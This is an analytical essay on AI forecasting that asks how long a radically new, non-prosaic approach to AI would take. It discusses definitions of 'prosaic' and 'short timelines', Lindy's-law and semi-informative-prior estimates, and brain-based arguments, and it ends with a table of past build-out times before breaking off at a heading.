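# Non-prosaic AI and short timelines: how long a radically new approach to AI would need

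## What counts as non-prosaic AI, and what counts as a short timeline

Most AI systems in use today rest on deep learning, in which a computer gradually adjusts the numerical weights of a large artificial neural network until its outputs come close to what its trainers want. The best-known of these systems are large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Some forecasters expect that more computing power and steady refinement of this approach will lead to machines that match or exceed human intelligence, an outcome the field calls prosaic AI. Others expect that someone must first find a substantially new way of building a learning machine, and the result would be non-prosaic AI.

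The two camps also tend to differ on dates. A forecaster with "short timelines" expects AI to transform the world soon, usually because of the recent success of LLMs. Transformative AI might come soon from known methods, late from a new approach, or, at least conceivably, soon from a new approach. Whether this last case is a serious possibility depends on how long a new approach needs and on what people mean by "non-prosaic" and "short". People use both words loosely enough that the same facts can support opposite answers.

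### Christiano's definition

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), set out the standard definition of prosaic AGI in November 2016. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Prosaic AGI can replicate human behaviour but "doesn't involve qualitatively new ideas" about how intelligence works. Christiano thought one plausible way to build it was to couple a large neural network that reproduces fast, intuitive human thought to simple mechanisms such as attention and short- and long-term memory.

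He argued that if AGI might arrive without any new idea, alignment researchers can already work on the problem it will pose, without waiting to see what it looks like. He put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%, which was enough for his argument. He also guessed that a person in 1990, forced to write down a concrete way AGI might work, could have given a 10–20% chance to the same cluster of possibilities.

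The phrase "no new ideas" still leaves room for improvements such as better architectures. Christiano expected the builders of prosaic AGI to learn a good deal along the way, and he listed model architectures, optimization strategies and auxiliary objectives (extra targets in training) among the details still open. A fundamentally new idea is an "unknown unknown", something nobody could have listed beforehand. For prosaic AGI, he wrote, a programmer can already write some code and say that it might work, given enough computing power and fiddling. He was contrasting this with alignment proposals, for which nobody knew what code to write, but the same test can be used to tell non-prosaic AI from prosaic AI.

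Christiano wrote the essay about seven months before researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design that nearly all LLMs now use. Many people equate "today's methods" with transformers, which count as prosaic under his definition even though it predates them.

### Degrees of novelty

The smallest change that might plausibly count as a new approach to AI is a new training stage for LLMs. Reasoning training is the obvious example. Developers give an LLM problems with checkable answers, let it write out long intermediate working, and use reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) to make it more likely to produce working that ends in a correct answer. The underlying network stays much the same. OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model of this kind, in September 2024.

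Replacing the transformer would go further. Candidates already exist, such as state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text instead of comparing each piece with the earlier ones, as a transformer does. Such a replacement would still learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in the direction that reduces its errors. Replacing deep learning itself would remove gradient descent too. A machine that learned by searching for short programs, with no trained network at its centre, would be non-prosaic by anyone's definition.

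The essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* offers a demanding standard, since its examples of significant ideas about intelligence include gradient descent, probability distributions, universal computation and search. A new training stage looks very small beside these. The essay describes a "conceptual AGI" view, on which humanity first makes AGI by combining such ideas, and progress waits for great natural philosophers to have many insights, some of them in sequence. The view leaves open whether humanity already has enough of the ideas. The essay's own position, held without great confidence, is that it does not. AGI might also come from a combination of old ideas that nobody has yet tried. Whether that is prosaic depends on whether the combination could have been written down today, and Christiano's test gives no crisp answer.

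The strong scaling hypothesis is at the other extreme. As quoted in *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, it holds that developers need only scale up one specific architecture, perhaps one that already exists, to reach transformative or superhuman capabilities. This is a stronger assumption than prosaic AI requires, because Christiano allowed designers to change the architecture along the way. The same post reports the opinion of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that GPT-N (some future model in OpenAI's GPT series) plus "a few other things" could lead to existentially dangerous AI. Such a system would be prosaic if the other things were additions like a memory store, but not if they included a new learning algorithm.

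Reasoning training is better classed as a refinement of prosaic AI than as a new approach. Reinforcement learning was decades old by 2024, and Christiano had said in 2016 that superhuman prosaic AGI would most likely come from it. The classification matters because reasoning training spread from one company's product to most of the leading developers in about a year, which would be a counterexample to the claim that new approaches are always slow if it counted as one. Since it is better seen as a refinement, its rapid spread is evidence about prosaic AI and almost no evidence about how long a real departure would take.

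What counts as prosaic also changes over time. In a December 2025 exchange on the forum LessWrong, one participant observed that every training technique becomes prosaic once it stops being new, and another suggested, half-jokingly, attaching a date to the term. The suggestion is sound, because a forecaster who asks how long a non-prosaic approach would take has to define "prosaic" by the methods known on the day of the forecast. Otherwise any new approach that succeeds will be reclassified as prosaic, and no non-prosaic approach will ever count as having arrived.

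### What has to arrive

There is no agreed definition of AGI. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* defines it by its consequences, as something that has very large effects on the world by the same sort of route as humanity does. Another working definition is AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Superintelligence is a stronger notion, meaning AI that far exceeds the most capable humans in practically every intellectual field. Transformative AI is AI that can change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Such AI need not resemble a human mind or even be fully general. A system that did only scientific research, but did it very well and very cheaply, might qualify.

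Definitions like these can move a forecast by decades. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI polled 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. The median respondent put a 50% chance of human-level AI 23 years away when the question was about tasks and 92 years away when it was about whole occupations.

Transformative capability is also distinct from transformative effect. A system has the capability when it *could* change the world on that scale, even if it isn't yet widely used. The effect comes later, after firms have bought the system, reorganized themselves around it and satisfied their regulators. People easily confuse the two, as they did in an argument from 2026. One forecaster gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, using the 90% definition. A reader replied that employment in knowledge work should in that case be collapsing by the end of 2027, and offered a bet at three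 to one. But the forecast was about what AI would be able to do, while the bet was about how employers would have responded. Both parties could be right, because AI might be able to do the jobs in December 2027 while most of the workers still held them.

### The LessWrong exchange

The question of how non-prosaic AI bears on timelines has a compact source. Quinn, a contributor to LessWrong, put a claim there in a single line: "nonprosaic ai will not be on short timelines". It grew out of an observation about Quinn's own forecasts, in which the probability of short timelines had come to match the probability of prosaic AI. Why the two should be connected is easiest to see written out:

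P(short) = P(short | prosaic) × P(prosaic) + P(short | non-prosaic) × P(non-prosaic)

If non-prosaic AI cannot come soon, the last term is zero, and the probability of short timelines cannot exceed the probability of prosaic AI. For the two to be equal, prosaic AI would also have to be nearly certain to come soon, a further assumption not discussed in the thread.

Quinn argued for dropping the last term with a thought experiment in which a radical paper appears tomorrow and supplants the entire literature on optimization, the mathematics by which learning systems improve themselves. Academics and companies would have to work out what the paper means and then how to build on it, and developers would have to build shared tools. These delays compound, and Quinn judged that together they would push the new approach past any timeline one would call short. Quinn ended the post by asking how flawed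 this reasoning was.

One respondent disputed the assumption that ideas begin in academia. DeepMind, Google's AI company, had outperformed the academic specialists in protein folding (predicting the shape of a protein), though this was not its main business. A new approach might likewise arise inside a company, which would release it only when it was strong enough to matter. Even a published approach might develop this way, because most people ignore most radical papers, and the one company that took such a paper seriously might keep quiet to preserve its lead. Quinn accepted the point but guessed that the path from Google Brain, then one of Google's research laboratories, to Google's products was also long, and somewhat like the path from a public paper to a product. This answer is weak because the time to a product is a matter of transformative effect, and a company could have a system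 of transformative capability without selling anything.

Another respondent asked what "short" meant, agreeing with Quinn if it was two years or less but suggesting that eight years might give a non-prosaic approach plenty of time. As a precedent, the respondent cited the seven years between AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, and GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019. Quinn replied that "short" had meant at most ten years, and that developer ecosystems can take longer than that to mature. The exception was a world in which one company drove transformative AI on its own, where in-house tools for a few teams would be enough. A mature ecosystem would matter in a world like theorist Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, where many separate AI services do the work and, according to Quinn, suppliers need shared tools to compete.

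The respondent argued from the AlexNet precedent and added that much of what the field had built up in those seven years, including funding and specialized chips, would also serve a new family of algorithms, so the next change of approach should take less than seven years. Quinn partly conceded, accepting that some futures contain both non-prosaic AI and short timelines, but held that such futures are much less probable than either prosaic AI soon or non-prosaic AI late.

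So the disagreement narrowed from whether such futures exist to how probable they are, and neither side gave a number. The concession was probably unavoidable once Quinn set the bound at ten years, since a seven-year precedent fits inside it. But that is a single precedent, and the respondent claimed only that eight years *might* be enough.

### How short is short

The same respondent remarked that many people still consider AGI in 15 or 20 years a short timeline. In 2016, Christiano similarly discussed powerful AI arriving "relatively soon", by which he meant the next 10 to 20 years. He used 15 years as the dividing line when he weighed the value of early alignment work. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* records a July 2021 remark by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who later worked on safety at the AI company Anthropic, that "the deadline might be very early indeed", but he gave no figure. An entrant in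 the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize, a 2022 essay competition, expected AGI around 2030 and described those eight years as little time left.

After that, people began to use "short" for shorter periods. By the time people on LessWrong were discussing o3, the reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024, "very short" could mean five years or less. The forecast of AGI by 2027 that prompted the offer of a bet covered about 18 months. Some people still used longer periods. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, written after the April 2025 publication of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, Tsvi disputed that AGI was extremely likely in under ten years, though he did not call it impossible. He also complained that people who work to reduce existential risk put too much of their effort into plans that help only if AGI arrives that soon.

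Only a minority of researchers at the time expected AGI even within five years. Of 138 researchers polled at a workshop of the 2024 ICLR conference, a major machine-learning meeting, 16.6% expected it within five years and 37% thought it was at least 20 years away.

"Short timelines" can therefore refer to at least three windows, of two years, eight years, or fifteen to twenty years. Counted from October 2026, they end in 2028, in 2034, and between 2041 and 2046. The end date depends on when the forecast was made. Christiano's 15 years, counted from 2016, end in 2031, so a forecaster who said "short" in 2016 may have had almost the same date in mind as one who says "eight years" today.

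### When the clock starts

The thread switches between two starting points for the window, today and the publication of the key idea. Let D be the discovery time, from now until someone finds the key idea. Let B be the build-out time, from the first convincing result to systems on an industrial scale, and let G be the time needed to close the capability gap between the new approach's first clearly useful system and transformative capability. If these stages follow one another, transformative capability arrives D + B + G from today, but only B + G after the idea is published.

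Quinn's claim uses the second clock. The thought experiment sets D to zero by supposing that the paper appears *tomorrow*. This assumption is generous to the new approach, and it would have made the claim very strong if the rest of the argument had held. If B + G alone exceeds ten years, even an immediate discovery would come too late. The assumption helps the reply much less. Even if eight years is enough for B and G together, non-prosaic AI arrives within ten years of today only if someone finds the idea in the next two. A fifteen-year window allows seven years for the search, and a twenty-year window allows twelve. Most forecasters measure "short" from today, so they cannot use the eight-year figure without also making an assumption about D.

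The second clock is also hard to apply, because publication may not mark the start of the work. A company that works on an idea in secret has finished part of the build-out before outsiders begin to count. An idea can also be public long before most researchers accept it. Quinn's imaginary paper convinces everyone at once, but some researchers were already training neural networks by gradient descent in the 1980s, a quarter of a century before AlexNet led the rest of the field to do the same.

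## How soon a new approach might be found

Forecasters know less about D, the time until someone finds the key idea, than about the other two parts of the total D + B + G. They can't measure progress towards an idea that nobody has had yet. Most estimates are based on how often comparable ideas came in the past, or on the human brain, which is evidence that a more powerful learning algorithm exists.

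### An estimate from Lindy's law

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, responds to readers who argue that LLMs cannot become AGI, so AGI needs a new approach and is too far off to worry about. He grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new approach, but disputes that it must therefore be that far off. He asks how far back in the history of LLMs one must go to find an ancestor they will share with AGI. His landmarks include neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with several layers of artificial neurons) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human ratings in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024.

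He expects AGI to still use neural networks, because the brain is a neural network, and probably deep learning as well. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus usually say the field went wrong with the transformer. On that view, the missing advance is about as large as the transformer, or at most as large as deep learning.

To put a date on such an advance, Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. Here the thing that lasts is the spell without another advance of the same size. Suppose the last one came *a* years ago, and that today is a random moment in the interval between it and the next one. The fraction of the interval already behind us is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next advance comes within *t* years if that fraction is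 at least a/(a + t), so

P(comparable advance within t years) = 1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

If the existing approach is *a* years old, the median wait for a new one is *a* years, and the chance of finding one reaches 25% after *a*/3 years. Transformers were nine years old in 2026, which gives a median of nine years and a 25th percentile of three. Deep learning was sixteen years old, which gives a median of sixteen years and a 25th percentile of about five. Alexander concludes that even a person who thinks LLMs are a dead end should see a 25% chance that the necessary advance arrives within three to five years. That is about when people who believe in LLMs expect AGI.

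Alexander gives the lower quartile but not the upper one, which is 3a. The formula that puts 25% on a new transformer within three years also puts 25% on a wait of more than 27 years. For deep learning, the corresponding figure is 48 years. The tail is so heavy that the average wait is infinite. This doesn't undermine Alexander's conclusion, since he wanted only to show that an early discovery is a real possibility, but it does mean that nobody can use the formula to argue that one is likely.

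### Which advances count, and how many

Alexander compiled the list by tracing today's chatbots back through the advances that led to them. It therefore omits advances that led elsewhere, such as the self-play methods that mastered Go, and covers the recent past in much more detail than the distant past. It has no entries between 1967 and 2010, although backpropagation, the procedure that made it practical to train networks with many layers, became widely known in 1986. In 1976 the multi-layer perceptron was nine years old, as the transformer is now, and the next landmark on the list was still 34 years away. The formula allows for this, since it gives about a one-in-five chance of a wait of at least 34 years, but the example is a reason for caution about the three-year figure.

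The answer depends almost entirely on the choice of landmark. If the 2024 step to reasoning was as big as whatever is still missing, *a* is 2 and the next such step can be expected by 2028. If AGI and LLMs will share nothing later than the multi-layer perceptron, *a* is 59. The formula converts a disputed judgement about how deep the flaw in LLMs lies into a date, but it does not help to make that judgement.

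One more advance may also not be enough. If the sceptics are right that the transformer did not lead to AGI, its successor might not either. The Lindy formula follows from assuming that advances of a given size arrive at a constant but unknown rate and averaging over the possible rates. On the same assumption, the chance of *k* such advances within *t* years is the formula's probability for one advance raised to the power *k*. The median wait is nine years for one advance on the scale of the transformer and about 22 years for two.

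| Years from 2026 | One advance like the transformer (a = 9) | Two like the transformer | One like deep learning (a = 16) | One like the multi-layer perceptron (a = 59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 3% | 11% | 3% |
| 8 | 47% | 22% | 33% | 12% |
| 15 | 63% | 39% | 48% | 20% |
| 20 | 69% | 48% | 56% | 25% |

These are only the chances of finding the idea, and building anything with it would take more time. The last column applies if "non-prosaic" is read strictly, to mean that the new approach doesn't use deep learning at all. In that column, the chance of a discovery within eight years is about one in eight.

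### More researchers, harder problems

Easy discoveries tend to come first, so the next one should take longer to find. Alexander replies that fields also gain researchers, and that the two effects usually cancel, keeping the time between advances about constant. Because AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented pace, and AI systems may soon join them, he regards the Lindy figure as an upper bound on the wait.

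To account for growth in research effort, one can measure the transformer's age in work done instead of years. By the same reasoning as before, the median then falls when the total work done since 2017 has doubled. If research effort has grown by 10% a year and continues to do so, that takes just under five years instead of nine. At 20% a year, it takes a little over three. A reader commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* gives the limiting case, in which the number of people who think about the timing of AI grows exponentially and half of them therefore live within one doubling of the end.

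But the calculation counts every researcher equally. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* argues that many new AI researchers scale up, apply or vary existing ideas, and that extra people can barely speed up work in which each insight depends on the last. D depends on the effort that goes into finding something other than LLMs. If that effort has stayed flat since 2017 because the money and the students went elsewhere, the median returns to nine years. If the problems have also become harder, it is longer. Alexander's "upper bound" therefore depends on an assumption about where the new researchers went, and he offers no evidence for it.

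Alexander also gives an argument that would make D very short. While LLMs keep improving with scale, he argues, the leading companies have no reason to risk money on anything else. If the improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing proposals, after which progress resumes. This requires one of those proposals to be right. That is quite possible, since neural networks existed long before anyone had the computing power to exploit them, but people who think the necessary ideas are still missing deny that any existing proposal is right.

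### Semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021) had already developed a similar but more careful method for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He asks what probability of AGI by 2036 a person should assign if they have been isolated since 1956, the year usually given for the start of AI research, and have since learned only how much effort the field has spent and that it has not built AGI.

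The simplest answer is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success and initially assumes that every value of that chance is equally likely. After *n* failed years, the probability of success within *t* more is t/(n + 1 + t), which is the Lindy formula with n + 1 in place of *a*. After 64 failed years, the probability of success within the next 16 is 20%.

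Davidson rejects this figure because in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of work and 91% in the first ten, which is absurd for a very ambitious research project. The result also depends on the length of each trial. The ten-year figure drops to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials. The Lindy formula has the same fault to a greater degree. One month after the transformer paper, it would have put the median wait for the next advance of that size at one month.

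His remedy is to choose the chance of success on the first trial by judgement. If that chance is 1/N, and one keeps Laplace's setting for how quickly failures count against success, the formula becomes

P(success within t years) = t/(n + N − 1 + t)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. For AGI, Davidson favours an N between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his central value, which lowers the 20% to 4%. He bases this range on several comparisons, none of which he considers strong. One is a set of eleven ambitious research goals that a serious scientific field set out to reach, for which the median time to success was 75 years. Researcher-years and computing power have both grown fast, so counting trials by either one raises the estimate by a factor of two to four. Davidson averages these versions, allows for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and estimates about an 8% chance of AGI by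 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

The 8% covers AGI by any route, including prosaic ones, so it is not an estimate of D. The correction is more useful than that figure. Suppose that someone in 2017 had given a 10% chance to a second advance of the transformer's size within a year, which is not a pessimistic estimate. Nine years have passed without one, so N is 10, *n* is 9 and the formula is t/(18 + t). The median wait is then 18 years and the 25th percentile is six. Modest initial scepticism therefore doubles Alexander's figures, while modest growth in research roughly halves his median. This kind of reasoning can support any median between about three and twenty years, and the choice within that range is a matter of taste.

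Davidson acknowledges that his method ignores all evidence about how close the field is to AGI. In 2021 he thought it therefore overstated the chances for the next few years, because the best systems of the day were far from general. That reason for lowering the estimates is much weaker now. A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects that it makes no sense to pick out a "first trial" of AGI research, let alone to assign it a probability. Davidson's defence is that the trials are only a device for spreading probability over the total effort required, and that his results come from the inputs rather than the device. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades they agreed with his main model to within a factor of two, because he left open how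 many steps remain.

### The brain as an existence proof

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, holds that LLMs will never become AGI. He expects AGI to be "brain-like AGI" instead, his term for general AI built on learning principles similar to the brain's. When asked for a date, he tends to say "probably 5 to 25 years", or 2030 to 2050 counting from 2025. He does not base this estimate on past rates. The range extends to superintelligence, but he expects the last stage to be very quick, so most of the time is spent finding the algorithm and getting it to do anything impressive.

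His main argument starts from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about a hundred million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and Byrnes thinks it runs more or less the same learning algorithm throughout, starting from random settings. If the cortex is less uniform than that, the argument can rest on the whole brain instead. The brain's design has to fit into the small human genome, and evolution had little time to add to it after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. People with that same design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, which have little to do with life on the savannah. So a fairly simple algorithm exists that can learn to do all this, but nobody yet knows what it is. Dozens of theories of the six layers contradict one another, and the simulations built on them are only toy models.

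If Byrnes is right about the cortex, that is a good reason to think there is something to find, but a much weaker reason to expect it by a particular date. Neuroscientists have spent decades and billions of dollars looking for the brain's learning algorithm without finding it. Byrnes acknowledges this, and takes it as evidence that the algorithm is hard to find, not that it is complicated. Simple ideas can take a long time to find. It was a very long time before anyone put wheels on suitcases, and statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, has remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, even though many proofs look short and elegant once someone has found them.

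These examples answer the objection that a powerful new approach would already have been found if it existed. But in each of them a simple idea went undiscovered for a long time, which suggests that how the cortex works could also go undiscovered for a long time. By Lindy's law, a search that has failed for fifty years will take a median of fifty more. The most natural way to avoid this conclusion is to count from a later date. One starting date Davidson considers is 2000, when computing power on the scale of the brain became affordable. Before that, nobody could have tested a correct theory at full size. A search that began in earnest in 2000 has a median of 26 more years and a 25th percentile of about nine, so roughly half of the probability lies beyond Byrnes's range.

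Byrnes does not claim much precision. He reminds readers who find his range too early that LLMs went from nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012. He tells those who find it too late that his view of current research makes him doubt that the new approach will arrive within five years, and that he cannot rule out a date as late as 2050. A critic who replied under the post thought the brain looked far more complex than an LLM, and noted that much of what makes LLMs work took many years to develop, although it would fit into a thirty-page guide.

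The magazine Asterisk has published a sympathetic essay on Byrnes's model of the brain. In the model, a learning subsystem that includes the cortex acquires knowledge during life, while a mostly hard-wired steering subsystem supplies the rewards that determine what it learns. According to the essay, AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but lack a good account of these rewards. Byrnes, by contrast, thinks the cortex's own algorithm is still unknown. If the essay is right, the missing idea could be an addition to deep learning rather than a replacement for it, which would make it likelier to come early, according to the Lindy argument. But the essay also estimates that refining and testing the model would require enormous brain-mapping projects and, even with them, more than a few years.

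### One idea or several

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen expects a much longer search than Byrnes does. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he put the chance of AGI at 3–10% in the next 10 to 15 years and another 40–45% in the 45 years after that, with a median of around 2075. He had little confidence in these numbers, which are based on the "conceptual AGI" view that progress requires several insights, some of them in sequence.

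He suggested modelling the wait with Erlang distributions, which describe the time until the last of several events that must happen one after another. The extended Lindy formula is a related but cruder method, and it reproduces his numbers surprisingly well. It gives an 8% chance that four advances on the scale of the transformer will arrive within ten years of 2026, and a median date of about 2074 for the fourth. The formula therefore roughly matches Benson-Tilsen's date of 2075 if four ideas are missing, and Alexander's 2035 if only one is. Neither man has a way to count the missing ideas, and Benson-Tilsen says he has almost no idea how much more understanding is necessary.

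Tsvi thinks the number is greater than one because of how evolution produced the human mind. In his debate with Demski, he argued that evolution found the many algorithmic ideas behind the mind through a vast search with very rich feedback, and that people have found few of them. He cited weaknesses of LLMs as a sign of what is missing: they did badly on novel tasks, they needed far more data than a child does, and a person who knew everything an LLM knows could do much more with it.

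Demski, who put about 50% on self-improving general intelligence by 2029, replied that the companies had already changed course when scaling alone proved insufficient. They made two large changes in four years, adding training on human ratings in 2022 and reasoning training in 2024. Both are refinements by the standard used here, so they are evidence of how fast prosaic AI improves but only weak evidence about D. Demski had a better reply about data. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters, transformers with modest changes reached roughly the level of GPT-2, so the data weakness does not call for a new approach. He also pointed out that researchers trying to make AI more capable can keep trying after failures, so they do not need a complete theory of what is missing.

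### Whether a new approach is needed

D matters only if LLMs and their refinements fall short of transformative capability. In 2025 most AI researchers seemed to think they would. The field's main scientific society convened a panel on the future of AI research (AAAI 2025), and 76% of respondents to its survey thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. According to van der Weij's LessWrong summary of the report, 475 people responded; 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies.

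The 76% is weaker evidence for non-prosaic AI than it sounds, because the question was about *scaling up* current approaches. A respondent who expected AGI from a transformer with a better memory and more reinforcement learning, which would be a prosaic system, could truthfully have answered "very unlikely". The sample also leans towards academics, who have less contact with the most capable systems than the people who build them, and the survey was taken when reasoning models were only a few months old.

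Several prominent researchers also leave open whether a breakthrough would replace today's methods or be added to them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research. He expected a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years, which is close to Byrnes's range. Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, had told Patel a month earlier that AGI was about a decade away and that the ability to keep learning was among the things still missing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that one or two more breakthroughs may be necessary.

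LeCun calls LLMs a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), and left Meta to build something else. Byrnes agrees with him about LLMs, and his test for AGI is whether a system can write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help.

Some doubts people held about LLMs in 2025 have not lasted. A standard example was ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Demski mentioned it in the debate as something people did much better than LLMs. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's model of that name had scored 97.5% on the original version. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the system into unfamiliar games without instructions. When this version came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%,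 which seemed to show a wide gap between people and AI. In September, OpenAI's model reached 62.7% under the standard test conditions, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Results like these count against the claim that LLMs and their descendants cannot cope with novelty, at least for novelty that fits into a puzzle or a game. They count for less against Byrnes, whose test requires years of unsupervised work in the real world, or against the complaint that LLMs learn from too much data, since a score doesn't reflect how much training it took. Still, each time a refinement of LLMs removes a supposedly basic limitation, a new approach is less likely to be necessary. A new approach is also less likely to attract attention, because it must first do something that LLMs cannot.

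### Current attempts

Most of the visible effort outside language models goes into world models, which learn to predict what will happen next in an environment and what an action would change. LeCun's version, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), is the best documented. It converts video into an abstract summary and predicts the summary of what comes next, rather than every pixel. A robot reaching for a cup needs to know where the cup is relative to its gripper, but not how light reflects off the glaze. If the predictions are good enough, a planning program can compare several possible movements before the robot makes any of them.

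Meta's V-JEPA 2 is the main published result. TuttoTech's *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) describes a model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained first on over a million hours of video and a million images, then on about 62 hours of robot control data. Researchers tried it on robot arms in two laboratories where they had collected no training data. It completed 65–80% of tasks that involved grasping and placing unfamiliar objects, and it planned up to thirty times faster than Nvidia's Cosmos, a rival world model. The settings were controlled and the tasks were simple. In October 2026 LeCun and four co-authors published H-JEPA, which stacks several such predictors. The upper levels predict further ahead, and their predictions serve as intermediate goals for the levels below.

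LeCun continues this work at AMI, which he founded after leaving Meta and which raised about a billion dollars in March 2026. He is sure that world models are the way forward, and if he is right then D is already over, because JEPA has been published and only needs to be built up until it closes the capability gap. JEPA also learns by gradient descent in a deep network, so it is still deep learning even though it differs from LLMs. Alexander made the same point about LeCun's views in general.

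*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* gives a good reason for caution. In it, Benson-Tilsen criticizes arguments of the form "we just need X", using self-play as his example. Programs that play Go against copies of themselves have only a limited version of what children do when they play, and success with it does not mean that the richer version is near. A robot arm that can usually put a cup down in the right place has a world model in a similarly limited sense.

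Others have also turned to world models, including Louis Castricato, who began to feel in his eighth year of research on language models that he was hitting a dead end, according to Associated Press' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). General Intuition trains models on recordings of video games, which show each action together with its consequence. Its MIRA model, developed with the French laboratory Kyutai, learned from 10,000 hours of the car-football game Rocket League and can simulate a four-player match in real time. ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille* reported that the company raised more than $650 million within a year. At a technology fair in Helsinki, company representative Vincent Mitchell said he expected thousands of kinds of robot in the near future, each for a narrowly defined task, and described AI for the physical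 world as still at an early stage.

MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, released an open-source world model called PAN 2 in November 2026. Like a JEPA, it predicts changes in an internal summary of a scene, but it then turns the summary back into video so researchers can compare the prediction with what happens. The university claims advanced results on several tests of physical understanding. Its president, Eric Xing, called the model a first step, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026).

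Another line of work aims at systems that keep learning after release, which today's LLMs do not do. Noeri, a company founded by two Stanford professors, announced $110 million for this purpose in November 2026. Its product analyzes a customer's data and then adjusts the instructions, tools and sometimes the weights of existing models, and a person approves each change. This is a refinement of prosaic AI, though it may prove valuable.

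The companies with the most ambitious aims have disclosed the least about their methods. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence had raised about three billion dollars by the spring of 2025, with no product and no public description of its method. David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing programs, founded Ineffable Intelligence around the start of 2026 and raised roughly a billion dollars for it. He wants systems to learn by reinforcement from their own experience instead of from human text, which is closer to Byrnes's picture of the brain than to an LLM. But reinforcement learning is an old idea, and Silver has not said publicly how he means to make it general. Outsiders cannot tell whether either company has found its key idea yet.

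The neuroscientific route has less backing and a longer timeline. The Astera Institute, a non-profit in California, funds efforts to learn from the brain how to build general intelligence. According to an estimate in Asterisk, the brain maps needed to test Byrnes's theory are more than a few years away. If the missing idea has to come from neuroscience, a discovery by 2028 looks very unlikely, and one by 2034 would require theorists to guess correctly before the maps are ready.

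## How long earlier changes of approach took to reach industrial scale

The case for a fast build-out in the LessWrong exchange relied on the seven years from AlexNet to GPT-2. Other methods have grown from a research paper into very large systems, and their dates show how much the build-out time B can vary. Diffusion models generate images by learning to remove random noise a little at a time. With AlphaFold, DeepMind overtook the specialists in protein folding.

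In the table, the first idea is the earliest publication of the method that the later systems used. The first convincing result is the first to match or beat established methods on a task specialists cared about. A system is at industrial scale if it is about as large as the systems the leading companies were building in its field at the time. Mass use starts when large numbers of people outside the field can use the method. The figures in brackets are years since the first idea in the third column and years since the first convincing result in the last two.

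| Approach | First idea | First convincing result | Industrial-scale system | Mass use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks | 1970: efficient backpropagation | October 2012: AlexNet wins the ImageNet contest (42) | February 2019: GPT-2 (6.3) | November 2016: neural networks in Google Translate (4.1) |
| Transformers | September 2014: attention in translation networks | June 2017: record translation scores (2.8) | May 2020: GPT-3 (2.9) | November 2022: ChatGPT (5.4) |
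| Diffusion image models | March 2015: images from reversed noise | June 2020: quality on a par with the best rivals (5.3) | April 2022: DALL-E 2 (1.8) | August 2022: Stable Diffusion (2.2) |
| Protein-structure prediction | September 2016: deep networks predict which parts of a protein touch | December 2018: AlphaFold wins the CASP contest (2.3) | November 2020: AlphaFold 2 (1.9) | July 2021: free public database (2.6) |
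| State-space models | August 2020: the memory method behind later models | December 2023: Mamba (3.3) | August 2024: Jamba 1.5 Large (0.7), or June 2026: Nemotron 3 Ultra (2.5) | None yet without attention layers |

The build-out took between eight months and a little over six years. The wait before it, from first idea to first convincing result, varied far more, from about two years to 42. The last four rows all describe deep networks that learn by gradient descent, so by a strict standard they are smaller changes within the approach in the first row. The first row, which is the slowest of the five, is therefore the table's only precedent for a radically new approach.

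### What filled the intervals

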